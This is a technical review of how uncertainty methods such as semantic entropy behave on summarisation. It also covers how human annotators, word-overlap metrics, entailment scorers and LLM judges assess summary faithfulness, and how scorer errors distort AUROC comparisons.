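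Semantic entropy uses a small model to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). It groups texts only if they entail each other, so it separates neutral pairs as well as contradictory ones. This does little harm in question answering, because different answers to the same question usually exclude one another, as Paris and Rome do for the capital of France. But two summaries of one article usually differ without contradicting each other. Even adding "twelve-week" to one of two identical summaries puts them in separate groups, because only the longer version entails the other.

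Kuhn and colleagues argue that "answering with inconsistent meanings shows poor reliability", and they list summarisation among the tasks where meaning is what users care about. Both points are reasonable, but semantic entropy detects differences in meaning, and different meanings are inconsistent only when the task has a single right answer.

Longer outputs make the problem worse, even in question answering. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of meaning groups when Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered the SQuAD questions. The model's answers were still very short, averaging 4.1 words across five question-answering datasets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B.

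One experiment suggests that summaries can score better when a model's samples vary more. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports how variation among one model's samples correlates with word overlap between output and reference. For German-to-English translation the correlation was moderately negative, as the theory behind variation-based uncertainty methods predicts. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, it was positive. Overlap with a single reference is a weak measure of a summary and doesn't test faithfulness, so this result doesn't prove that varied samples go with faithful summaries. It does show that the correlation these methods rely on can hold for translation but reverse for summarisation.

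### How much people vary

A natural standard for a model's variation is how much people vary on the same task. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured this on four tasks where several people had written a text for each input. They trace the variation to people choosing different things to say and putting the same thing in different words. Grouping texts by meaning removes only the variation in wording.

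For each input, the researchers drew ten outputs from a model and measured the distance between pairs of them. They did the same for pairs of human texts. They used three distances, each running from 0 to 1: the share of words or short runs of words that don't match, the same share for parts of speech, and the distance between vectors that represent the meaning of each text. They then subtracted the average human distance from the average model distance,

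$$\mu_{M}(x)-\mu_{H}(x),$$

where $M$ stands for the model, $H$ for the human writers and $x$ for the input. A negative value means that the model varies less than people do.

| Task | Inputs | Model | Model's variation compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-German translation | 500 sentences | OpusMT | Much lower |
| Sentence simplification | 2,000 sentences | Flan-T5-large | Somewhat lower |
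| Story writing | 759 prompts | GPT-2 large | Moderately higher |
| Dialogue | 1,028 conversations | DialoGPT-medium | Moderately higher |

People's responses varied least in translation and simplification, where the source determines the content, and most in dialogue. "Fantastic, thank you!" and "I asked you first" are both normal replies to "How is your day?", though they have nothing in common. Story writing has no right answer for an output to match, and often no source to be faithful to. The same amount of disagreement between samples could therefore be worrying in a translation but normal in a conversation.

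Individual examples show that variation is only loosely tied to error. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten of OpusMT's samples contained the same phrase, "vorsichtig reagiert". That phrase is good German, and some of the translators used it too, so the model's lack of variety did no harm. In one dialogue, a speaker says they need to take a business call. All the human replies were short ways of saying "go ahead", whereas DialoGPT produced long and varied statements such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". Here the extra variety did go with bad replies, and Giulianelli and colleagues found the same in many of the dialogues where the model matched people worst.

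Variation well beyond what people show may therefore be a useful warning, but measuring it requires several human texts for each input, which a user with a new document doesn't have. Human-like variation also doesn't guarantee quality. In one dialogue, DialoGPT gave several incoherent replies to a marriage proposal, even though its distances matched the human ones well. Measured human variation also depends on how researchers collect the texts. One person asked to write several versions may try to make them different, while several people working separately may all write the first thing that comes to mind.

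The models are small and several years old, and summarisation wasn't among the tasks. Summarisation probably falls between translation and dialogue, because the source limits what a summary may say but lets the writer choose which facts to include. Checking this would require several independent human summaries of each article, and Giulianelli and colleagues point out that datasets with multiple references are scarce.

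### When several answers are adequate

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, tested the problem on questions with more than one good answer. For example, "What is a date?" could be about a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three answers has made no mistake, but its semantic entropy is as high as that of a model that gives three different wrong answers.

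They propose to measure how often a model's samples are adequate instead of how similar they are. A judge, in their case another language model, decides separately for each sample $y_n$ whether it is an adequate response to the prompt $x$. The confidence score, which they call PROBAR, is the share that pass:

$$\mathrm{PROBAR}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(y_n\text{ is adequate for }x\big).$$

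The researchers used OPT models, as Kuhn and colleagues had, and drew ten samples per prompt. There were three kinds of prompt: questions about a passage, some ambiguous and some not (Abg-COQA); 1,070 ambiguous questions without a passage (AmbigQA); and 100 unfinished texts for which the model had to supply the next word (Provo). For the Provo texts, about 40 people had each suggested a next word. The researchers then tested how well each score predicted whether the model's chosen answer was correct. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison. One exception was AmbigQA with the 13-billion-parameter model.

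The most informative check used 50 ambiguous passage questions that the researchers had annotated by hand. They calculated semantic entropy from groups of answers made by people, which removed any mistakes by the grouping model. The automatic version of PROBAR still did better. If that holds beyond 50 questions, better paraphrase detection won't be enough to fix semantic entropy on prompts with several good answers.

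PROBAR also did better on the unambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz think this is because a judge that reads the passage can catch an answer that is wrong in every sample. The comparison therefore reflects more than how each method handles ambiguity, because PROBAR uses a second model to check the answers and semantic entropy doesn't. The AmbigQA results are weaker evidence about varied meanings, because the models' answers there mostly varied only in wording. All the responses were short, and Ilia and Aziz warn that the judge would need to be checked again on longer answers.

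### Ways to allow for varied summaries

The least drastic change to semantic entropy replaces yes-or-no groups with degrees of similarity. Nguyen and colleagues do this with a score called semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE),

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(y_i,y_j)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $f$ is the similarity of two outputs and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much the closest matches dominate. The score falls as outputs become more alike. They prove that the version of semantic entropy that simply counts samples is a special case, in which all outputs in a group are equally similar and outputs in different groups have no similarity at all.

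Suppose five summaries of one article all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, and five summaries of another article have a similarity of 0.2. Each summary has a similarity of 1 to itself, and $\tau$ is 1. If no summary entails another, semantic entropy is 1.61 for both articles, but SNNE is −2.30 for the first and −2.03 for the second, so it can still rank them. However, five copies of the same wrong summary would have an SNNE of −2.61, the lowest uncertainty of the three sets.

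Nguyen and colleagues tested this on summaries, using Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model and two summarisation datasets. SNNE had a clearly higher average PRR than semantic entropy. Among the existing methods that need only the generated text, simple word overlap between samples did best, although it had done much worse on question answering. All their tests used single-sentence outputs, and they leave paragraphs to future work.

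Another option is to compare single facts. If one sampled summary reports nine dropouts, a method can look for other samples that support or contradict that number, and ignore those that don't mention dropouts. Leaving out a fact then no longer counts as disagreement. *AGSC* (2026) applies a version of this idea to long texts. When the comparison model returns a neutral verdict, AGSC looks at the gap between the model's entailment and contradiction scores. Based on that gap, it skips content that looks irrelevant and splits content that looks uncertain or complex into smaller pieces. Its worked examples come from LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, not from summaries. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* tests summaries, with five sampled runs for each task, but it uses single facts to grade the summaries, not to compare samples. Neither comparing facts nor comparing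 whole summaries will catch an error that appears in every sample.

A method must use the source to catch that kind of error. PROBAR could do this if its judge read the trial report alongside each sample. The five faithful summaries would then get a confidence of 1, and the five copies of "nineteen people dropped out" would get 0 if the judge noticed the mistake. Ilia and Aziz have tested PROBAR only on short answers and next words. Using the source this way would also make the uncertainty method very similar to a correctness function. If similar judges produce both the uncertainty scores and the correctness labels, the scores and labels may agree partly because the judges make the same mistakes.

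*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) has the model assess its own samples. The method groups eight additional samples with a small entailment model, presents the groups to the model as options, and measures the model's confidence by the probabilities it gives them. The scores could still be useful when every summary has its own group, because the model can prefer some options to others. The researchers report that the method beat the others on XSum and two question-answering datasets.

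The most ambitious approach tries to separate variation that comes from an open choice from variation that comes from missing knowledge. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* uses disagreement between different models as a second source of evidence. On XSum, this disagreement had a correlation of −0.213 with word overlap, which is in the expected direction but weak, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in overlap scores. Two models can also disagree because they tend to select different facts, or agree because they share a misreading.

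Ilia and Aziz suggest combining semantic entropy with PROBAR in future work. If both are high, the model probably has several good answers. If semantic entropy is high and PROBAR is low, it probably lacks the knowledge to answer. They also describe earlier methods that rewrite an ambiguous input in several clearer ways and compare the answers, so that differences between readings of a question aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

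The equivalent for summaries would be an instruction specifying what to include, such as "give the main result and the number of people who dropped out". The model would lose most of its freedom to choose facts, and samples that still differed would more often contradict each other. Liang and colleagues argue more generally that the boundary between irreducible uncertainty and missing knowledge depends on what is available to the model. The same model's summaries of the same report could therefore vary harmlessly under one instruction but reveal missing knowledge under another.

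## How people and automatic scorers judge summaries

Researchers usually treat human labels of whether a summary is correct as the truth, and rate automatic scorers by how well they reproduce those labels. But people often disagree about summaries and miss errors in them, so the human labels need checking too.

### What annotators do

Annotators can judge a whole summary, each sentence or the exact words that are wrong. In *SummEval* (2020), five crowd workers and three experts graded each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (faithfulness), fluency and relevance. Sixteen models had written the summaries for 100 news articles. Such grades don't show where a summary went wrong, and turning them into yes-or-no labels requires a rule. *TRUE* (2022), which combines several older datasets, counts a *SummEval* summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5 for consistency.

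In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had three crowd workers judge each sentence in the context of its summary. The workers first decided whether the sentence was factual according to the article. If it wasn't, they chose the type of error, such as a wrong date, an unclear pronoun or information missing from the article. In an earlier pilot, annotators agreed less when they graded whole summaries.

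Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, asked annotators to mark the exact words that the source didn't support and explain why. Each marked span got one of three labels: "unwanted" for a clear and unwelcome error, "benign" for an unsupported addition that is true or sensible, and "questionable" for a case on which people might reasonably differ. The worst label in a summary became the label for the whole summary. The choice of which labels count as errors matters a lot. Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, 49% had an unwanted error, but 84% had at least one span with some label. (Bao and colleagues had selected hard cases, so neither figure is the model's usual error rate.)

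Having people judge summaries takes time. For *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) hired professional linguists to judge summaries of interviews and city council meetings, using transcripts of 800 to 1,200 words. Each annotation took an average of 36 minutes for the task that included faithfulness and relevance, and 24 minutes for completeness. At 36 minutes each, 200 annotations would take 120 hours. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) says that evaluating even 100 summaries per model can take weeks.

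### How far they agree

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when errors are rare. If two annotators each call 90% of sentences faithful, they will agree on 82% of sentences even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the two annotators agree on 91% of sentences, kappa is $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.5$. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to several annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for grades. All three are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

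| Source | What annotators judged | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* | Whole summaries, graded 1 to 5 | Crowd workers | Alpha 0.49 |
| *SummEval* | The same | Experts, before and after a second round | Alpha 0.41, then 0.71 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Sentences | Trained crowd workers | Kappa 0.58 |
| Tang and colleagues | Sentences | Professional linguists | Kappa 0.42 (interviews), 0.34 (meetings) |
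| Bao and colleagues | Spans, reduced to one label per summary | Mostly specialists, after discussion | Alpha 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the classes |

These projects used different questions and texts, so the table doesn't show which project had the best annotators. The two highest figures also come from annotators who had reconsidered their first judgements. In *SummEval*, the experts could see one another's scores in the second round. In the first round of FaithBench, where annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Discussion may well have improved the final labels, but the final agreement doesn't show how reliable one person working alone would be.

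Crowd workers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *SummEval*, they agreed slightly more than the experts did in their first round, but their average grades had almost no correlation with the experts' grades. The crowd workers' grades followed similar patterns on all four qualities, which suggests they were grading each summary on their overall impression. The experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation, so they were probably better at distinguishing a well-written summary from a faithful one.

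*LongEval* (2023) describes a more direct test, in which annotators looked for errors that researchers had deliberately put into summaries. Crowd workers with good approval records were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Agreement between annotators (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.15 for the crowd workers and 0.71 for the freelancers.

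Training can close much of this gap. Pagnoni and colleagues gave their crowd workers a tutorial, required a score above 85% on a qualification test, and kept checking their work with artificial errors. The workers' majority verdict agreed closely with one expert's (kappa 0.86), although that comparison covered only 20 summaries.

Even skilled annotators may judge something other than what the researchers asked them to. The linguists in TofuEval had to explain each error they reported, and their explanations showed that they sometimes called a sentence unfaithful because the summary was incomplete or the sentence was off topic. The researchers reviewed the explanations and removed these false reports, which would have mixed coverage and relevance into the faithfulness labels.

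Crowd workers agree more when the questions are narrower. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) broke the content of summaries into small units and asked crowd workers to match them one at a time. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was about 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 for crowd workers in two earlier collections. However, this task measures which content a summary shares with a reference, not whether the source supports everything in the summary.

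### The errors people miss

Older summarisation models often made errors that were easy to see. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of the one-sentence XSum summaries they collected, and some sentences were too garbled to mean anything. Current models write fluently, so annotators can no longer rely on poor grammar as a warning sign. These models also reword their sources heavily, which makes it harder to find the passage that supports or contradicts a sentence. Bao and colleagues built a tool that highlights source sentences similar in meaning to the words an annotator selects, because searching for exact matches helped only to a limited extent.

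*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives examples of errors in summaries of a research paper. A GPT model wrote that Claude had the smallest gap from human writing, but the paper reported that result for GPT. A Claude model wrote that the researchers had measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, but they had used Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini called the FaStFact method "FactCheck". All three errors sound plausible, and an annotator would have to look up each detail to notice them.

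Re-checking older labels has revealed many missed errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a human review of possible errors that a language model had found in DeFacto, a dataset of labelled summaries. Of 500 summaries labelled "consistent", 128 contained errors. A test using the original labels would therefore have marked a perfect scorer wrong on at least a quarter of the 500.

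Part of the problem may be how people combine their judgements of separate sentences. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators who label whole summaries apply this rule. They had five openly available models label each sentence, then compared the human label for the summary with the minimum and the average of the models' labels. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. The average correlated more strongly with the human labels than the minimum did for all five models on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five models on the other two.

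The correlations are only indirect evidence, because one false alarm by a model changes the minimum more than the average. Zhang and colleagues checked the models against 492 hand-labelled sentences and concluded that the models' errors were too small to explain the result. Their manual audit, which is easier to interpret, covered summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences they reviewed, 61 were unfaithful. Summaries flagged by all five models made up 2% of those labelled faithful in one dataset but 40% in another, so label quality varies a great deal between datasets.

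*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a similar review, in which people decided cases where language models' verdicts differed from the original labels. They sided with the models in most cases, and the share of *SummEval* examples labelled as hallucinated rose from 18.4% to 20.5%. The models had often given detailed reasons, which may have helped the reviewers find real errors but may also have persuaded them to accept doubtful ones.

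Some disagreements remain after careful review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to find suspect labels in fact-checking datasets, then checked them by hand, corrected the mistakes and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate dataset. I think separating ambiguous examples is better than forcing a yes or no on every example, as long as the test results include the number set aside.

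### Word overlap

The automatic scorers that need the least compute compare a summary with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing other words in between. Recall is the share of the reference that matches, precision is the share of the summary that matches, and F1 combines the two.

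Suppose the reference is "The cat chased the mouse" and the summary is "The cat was chased by the mouse". All five words of the reference appear in the seven-word summary, in the right order. ROUGE-L recall is 1, precision is 5/7, and

$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\times5}{7+5}\approx0.83.$$

The summary gets a high score even though it reverses what happened. He and colleagues use the last summary in the table to show that the same message can be expressed in different words.

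| Summary | Same meaning as the reference? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat was chased by the mouse | No | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| The mouse was chased by the cat | Yes | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The mouse was pursued by the kitty | Yes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give the first two summaries the same scores, and ROUGE-L scores the false one higher. With any cut-off between 0.50 and 0.83, ROUGE-L would label the false summary correct and both true ones incorrect.

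A reference also shows only one acceptable choice of content, and it may not be a good summary. The experts in *SummEval* gave the reference summaries average scores of 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. They gave 4.16 and 4.14 to LEAD-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article.

### Similarity of meaning

BERTScore replaces exact matching with vectors from BERT, an older language model that represents each token in its context. It compares every token in the summary with every token in the reference and keeps the best match for each:

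$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\cos(y_i,r_j),\qquad R=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\cos(y_i,r_j).$$

Here $y_i$ and $r_j$ are the vectors for the $m$ tokens of the summary and the $n$ tokens of the reference. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. F1 again combines the precision $P$ and the recall $R$.

This gives "kitty" credit for resembling "cat", but it doesn't distinguish the roles of the cat and the mouse well enough. If the five shared words each match at 0.9 and the extra words "was" and "by" at 0.6, precision is 0.81, recall is 0.90, and F1 is about 0.86. These similarities are invented, and the real vectors would somewhat reflect the change of roles. But each word still has a close match in the other text, so the reversed summary should get a high score.

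In early tests, small choices in how an automatic score was calculated could change how well it appeared to work. *SummEval* ranked summarisation models by each automatic score and by experts' grades for consistency, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). Tau was 0.71 for ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words, but 0.15 for ROUGE-L. For BERTScore, it was 0.66 with recall and 0.04 with F1. Ranking models by the length of the passages they copied from the article gave 0.65, because models that copied whole sentences were rarely unfaithful. These results concern the average quality of models, so they don't show that any of the scores can pick out a single bad summary.

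### Entailment with the source

An entailment scorer compares the summary with the source instead of a reference. SummaC splits both texts into sentences and uses a natural language inference model to estimate how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence. Its simplest version keeps the strongest support for each summary sentence and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{score}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i e(d_i,s_j),$$

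where $e(d_i,s_j)$ is the entailment score for source sentence $d_i$ and summary sentence $s_j$.

If the source contains "The cat chased the mouse", a good inference model should classify "The cat was chased by the mouse" as a contradiction, and the score should be close to 0. The paraphrase that uses "kitty" should score close to 1. A weaker model may still make mistakes because the sentences share words.

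Comparing sentences one pair at a time works poorly when a summary sentence draws on several parts of the source. In the invented drug trial from the previous section, the total of 400 participants comes from adding two groups of 200. In other cases, one source sentence might identify a person and another might explain what that person did. AlignScore compares each summary sentence with larger chunks of the source, and its developers trained it on several kinds of text comparison. MiniCheck also checks whether a text supports a statement. Its developers had GPT-4 write training examples with errors because human-labelled data was scarce.

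How a scorer combines sentence scores also matters. *Faithful by Design* (2026) uses a small inference model to check summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model estimates the probability that the trial record entails each summary sentence, and the faithfulness score is the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5. If three sentences have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, this score is 0.67 and the average probability is 0.65. Either could pass a summary with a serious error in its last sentence. Using the minimum, 0.05, would catch the error, but one mistake by the inference model would then be enough to fail a faithful summary.

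### Questions and answers

Question-based scorers compare short answers drawn from the texts instead of comparing the texts directly. One kind generates questions about the summary, answers each from the summary and again from the source, and compares the two answers. For the reversed summary, it might generate the question "What was chased?" The answer is "the cat" in the summary and "the mouse" in the source, so the mismatch reveals the error. If it generates only "Which animals were involved?", the answers match and the scorer misses the error. The scorer can also fail by writing an unclear question, finding the wrong answer or treating two wordings of the same answer as different.

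SummaQA hides names in source sentences and has a question-answering model fill the gaps using the summary. This tests whether the summary kept important information, but it can miss unfaithful summaries. Suppose the source is "Tom chased Jerry" and the summary is "Tom was chased by Jerry". The summary doesn't show who chased Jerry, but a model that has to fill the gap in "___ chased Jerry" with a name will probably choose Tom, so the reversed summary would pass.

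### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads instructions, the summary and usually a source or a reference, then gives a verdict, a grade or an explanation. Some tests use the probability that the judge assigns to "faithful" instead of its written verdict. The judge can assess the whole summary at once or check its sentences or claims separately.

A judge's inputs determine what it can assess. He et al. used GPT-3.5 as a judge in four ways: with the source, with a reference, with both and with neither. A judge with only the reference can detect that the cat and mouse have swapped roles, but it can't tell whether a fact missing from the reference was invented or reasonably chosen from the source. A judge with only the summary can still grade fluency, but any grade for faithfulness is a guess. It might reject the reversed sentence because mice don't usually chase cats, which would be a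 mistake if the source was a story about a mouse chasing a cat.

Even when it has the source, a judge may rely on its own knowledge. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage, and a judge trained to favour true statements could easily mark it as faithful.

Small changes in the instructions can have large effects. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tried several prompts on the same summaries of council meetings. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 69% with one whole-summary prompt and 83% with another. (The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries that a scorer recognises. Guessing gives 50%.)

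Judges may also be inconsistent. Tang and colleagues ran the same prompts three times. GPT-4's verdicts were nearly the same each time, with a kappa of at least 0.90, but Vicuna-13B, a small open model, reached only 0.35 to 0.38. Asking Vicuna to explain its verdicts lowered its kappa to between 0 and 0.11. Although GPT-4 was consistent, its balanced accuracy was only 64% and 75% on the two sets of summaries about main topics.

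### Which scorers notice omissions

A scorer that checks only whether the source supports the summary can't detect omissions, so it would pass the thin summary of the drug trial. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports that faithfulness tends to fall as summaries get longer, and therefore averages faithfulness with a separate completeness score.

ROUGE recall and BERTScore recall fall when a summary omits content, but only if the reference includes that content. SummaQA can detect a missing name, because without it the question-answering model has no good way to fill the gap in the question. An LLM judge can check for omissions if it has the source and its prompt tells it to.

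Tang and colleagues found a better way for people to do this. When annotators graded completeness from 1 to 5, the order in which they read the summaries affected what they thought a summary should include. So the researchers had an annotator first write down the key points that an ideal summary should contain, then check which of them each summary included:

$$\mathrm{completeness}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\text{the summary contains key point }k_i).$$

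For the invented trial, the key points might be that the drug did about as well as the placebo, that 400 people took part and that nine dropped out because of dizziness. A summary that gives only the first two has a completeness of 2/3. The list is still one person's opinion of what matters, but writing it down means every summary is judged by the same standard.

On the dialogue summaries in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 was good at noticing "missed turns", apparently places where a summary leaves out something a speaker said. It did worse at noticing changed meaning, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 70B. The paper suggests that the models accept changes in meaning that its fairly strict annotators did not. If so, the models and annotators disagree partly about how much a summary may change the meaning, rather than about what the source says.

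### How closely scorers match people

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested automatic scorers on summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo and four smaller open models. For summaries of a conversation's main topic, AlignScore had a balanced accuracy of 66% on interviews and 63% on council meetings. Most scorers did better on marginal topics, where most of the summarisation models added more outside information. These additions bring in unfamiliar names and events, which are easier to notice than a subtle change of meaning.

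Tamber and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025. AggreFact contains summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, which were leading models before ChatGPT. The summaries in RAGTruth come from models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the council-meeting summaries come from TofuEval. FaithBench uses ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are the balanced accuracies for some of the better versions of each scorer:

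| Scorer | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large, by claim | 74% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 80% | 79% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-4o judge, whole summary | 80% | 85% | 82% | 63% |
| o3-mini judge, whole summary | 83% | 83% | 76% | 63% |

GPT-4o did best on average, at 77%, while the much smaller MiniCheck reached 74%. All four scorers would be wrong often enough to affect a test of uncertainty methods.

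For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues chose articles on which existing scorers, including GPT-4o, often disagreed about the summaries. The results therefore show how well scorers handle hard cases, not how they would do on a random set of summaries. The treatment of doubtful cases also matters. GPT-4o scored 56% in the original test, which counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent. It scored 63% when Tamber and colleagues left out both groups and also changed how they combined the annotators' labels.

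FaithJudge got much better results by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people had marked in them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. The method is useful for comparing many new models on a fixed set of articles, but the 84% figure doesn't apply when a user has a new document with no labelled summaries.

OpenAI's o3-mini is now an old model, and newer judges may do better, but the evidence from 2026 is still mixed. Performance in *DIAL-SUMMER* was only 60 to 70% even with the best instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. Errors on single sentences add up in longer summaries. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each faithful sentence, it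 will flag at least one sentence in 57% of faithful eight-sentence summaries.

### Error rates to check before using a scorer

A user needs to know both how often the scorer passes an unfaithful summary and how often it rejects a faithful one, because overall accuracy combines the two. On FaithBench, the best version of FaithJudge passed 74 of 396 summaries that contained unwanted errors (19%) and rejected 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%).

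The effect of those rates depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, 50 of them are unfaithful, and the scorer makes mistakes at the same rates. It will correctly flag about 41 summaries and wrongly flag about 126. Only a quarter of the flagged summaries will be unfaithful, and the model's apparent error rate will be 17% instead of 5%. If 600 of the 1,000 summaries were unfaithful, the scorer would flag about 541, so the apparent error rate would be too low. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that automatic scorers misjudge the factual accuracy of whole systems and do so inconsistently, and this effect is one possible cause.

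The two rates can also change with the kind of text and the model that wrote the summaries. Of the scorers that Santilli and colleagues tested, AlignScore and prompted judges matched human labels best, but the tests covered only short answers to questions. They recommend rechecking a judge against people for each new task and dataset. For summaries, the check should use the same source type, length and summarisation model as the planned test. This matters because a scorer's results can differ between datasets, as when Bespoke-MiniCheck scored about 79% on three of the datasets that Tamber and colleagues used and 56% on the fourth.

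## How scoring errors change which method looks best

When a scorer mislabels summaries, the AUROC of every uncertainty method can change, but the effect on their ranking depends on which summaries it mislabels. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores (label noise), every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the best method still ranks first given enough summaries. If a property such as length affects both the errors and the uncertainty scores (shared bias), a poor method can score higher than a good one.

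### Random errors

AUROC compares outputs labelled right with outputs labelled wrong, and a scorer's errors put some outputs in the wrong group. Let $a$ be the share of wrong outputs among those labelled right, and $b$ the share of right outputs among those labelled wrong. Let $A$ be the AUROC that a method would get with perfect labels. If we draw one output from each group, there are four possibilities:

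| Truth about the output labelled right | Truth about the output labelled wrong | How often this happens | Chance that the output labelled wrong has the higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| Right | Right | $(1-a)\,b$ | $1/2$ |
| Wrong | Wrong | $a\,(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| Wrong | Right | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

The two middle rows have a chance of one half because both outputs are really of the same kind, and random errors favour neither. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the pair counts backwards. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the measured AUROC:

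$$A'=A(1-a-b)+\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

The same equation can be written as $A'-\tfrac12=(1-a-b)(A-\tfrac12)$. Errors therefore multiply a method's margin over chance by $1-a-b$. This factor depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every method and leaves their order unchanged. The order would reverse only if $a+b$ were above 1, meaning the labels were worse than random.

Santilli and colleagues derive a longer version of this formula. Random errors move AUROC towards 0.5, so when they call it "unbiased" under such errors, this is true only in the sense that the errors give no method an advantage over another. They also call $a$ and $b$ the false positive and false negative rates. Those terms usually mean the share of wrong outputs that a scorer passes and the share of right outputs that it rejects, and putting the usual rates into the formula gives the wrong answer.

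If half the outputs are correct and the scorer flips each label with probability $p$, then $a=b=p$ and the formula becomes

$$A'=A(1-2p)+p.$$

Ielanskyi and colleagues publish this version, and their derivation assumes balanced classes. The underlying idea is older. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues studied several kinds of label corruption and showed that one can train a classifier to maximise AUROC without knowing how often the labels are wrong.

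### Why noise costs more when errors are rare

Suppose a method has a true AUROC of 0.85 and the scorer flips 10% of the labels. If half the outputs are correct, the measured AUROC is $0.85\times0.8+0.1=0.78$.

Now suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct. The scorer labels 90 of those 900 wrong, and it labels 10 of the 100 wrong outputs right. Of the 180 outputs labelled wrong, half are correct, so $b$ is 0.5. Only 10 of the 820 outputs labelled right are wrong, so $a$ is about 0.01. The measured AUROC is now about 0.67, but the formula for balanced classes would still give 0.78.

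| Share of outputs that are correct | $a$ | $b$ | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.85 | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Noise also makes methods harder to tell apart. When 90% of the outputs are correct, a true AUROC difference of 0.05 between two methods shrinks to 0.024. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.024 with or without the noise (again assuming normally distributed scores). Detecting the difference therefore takes about four times as many outputs as with perfect labels.

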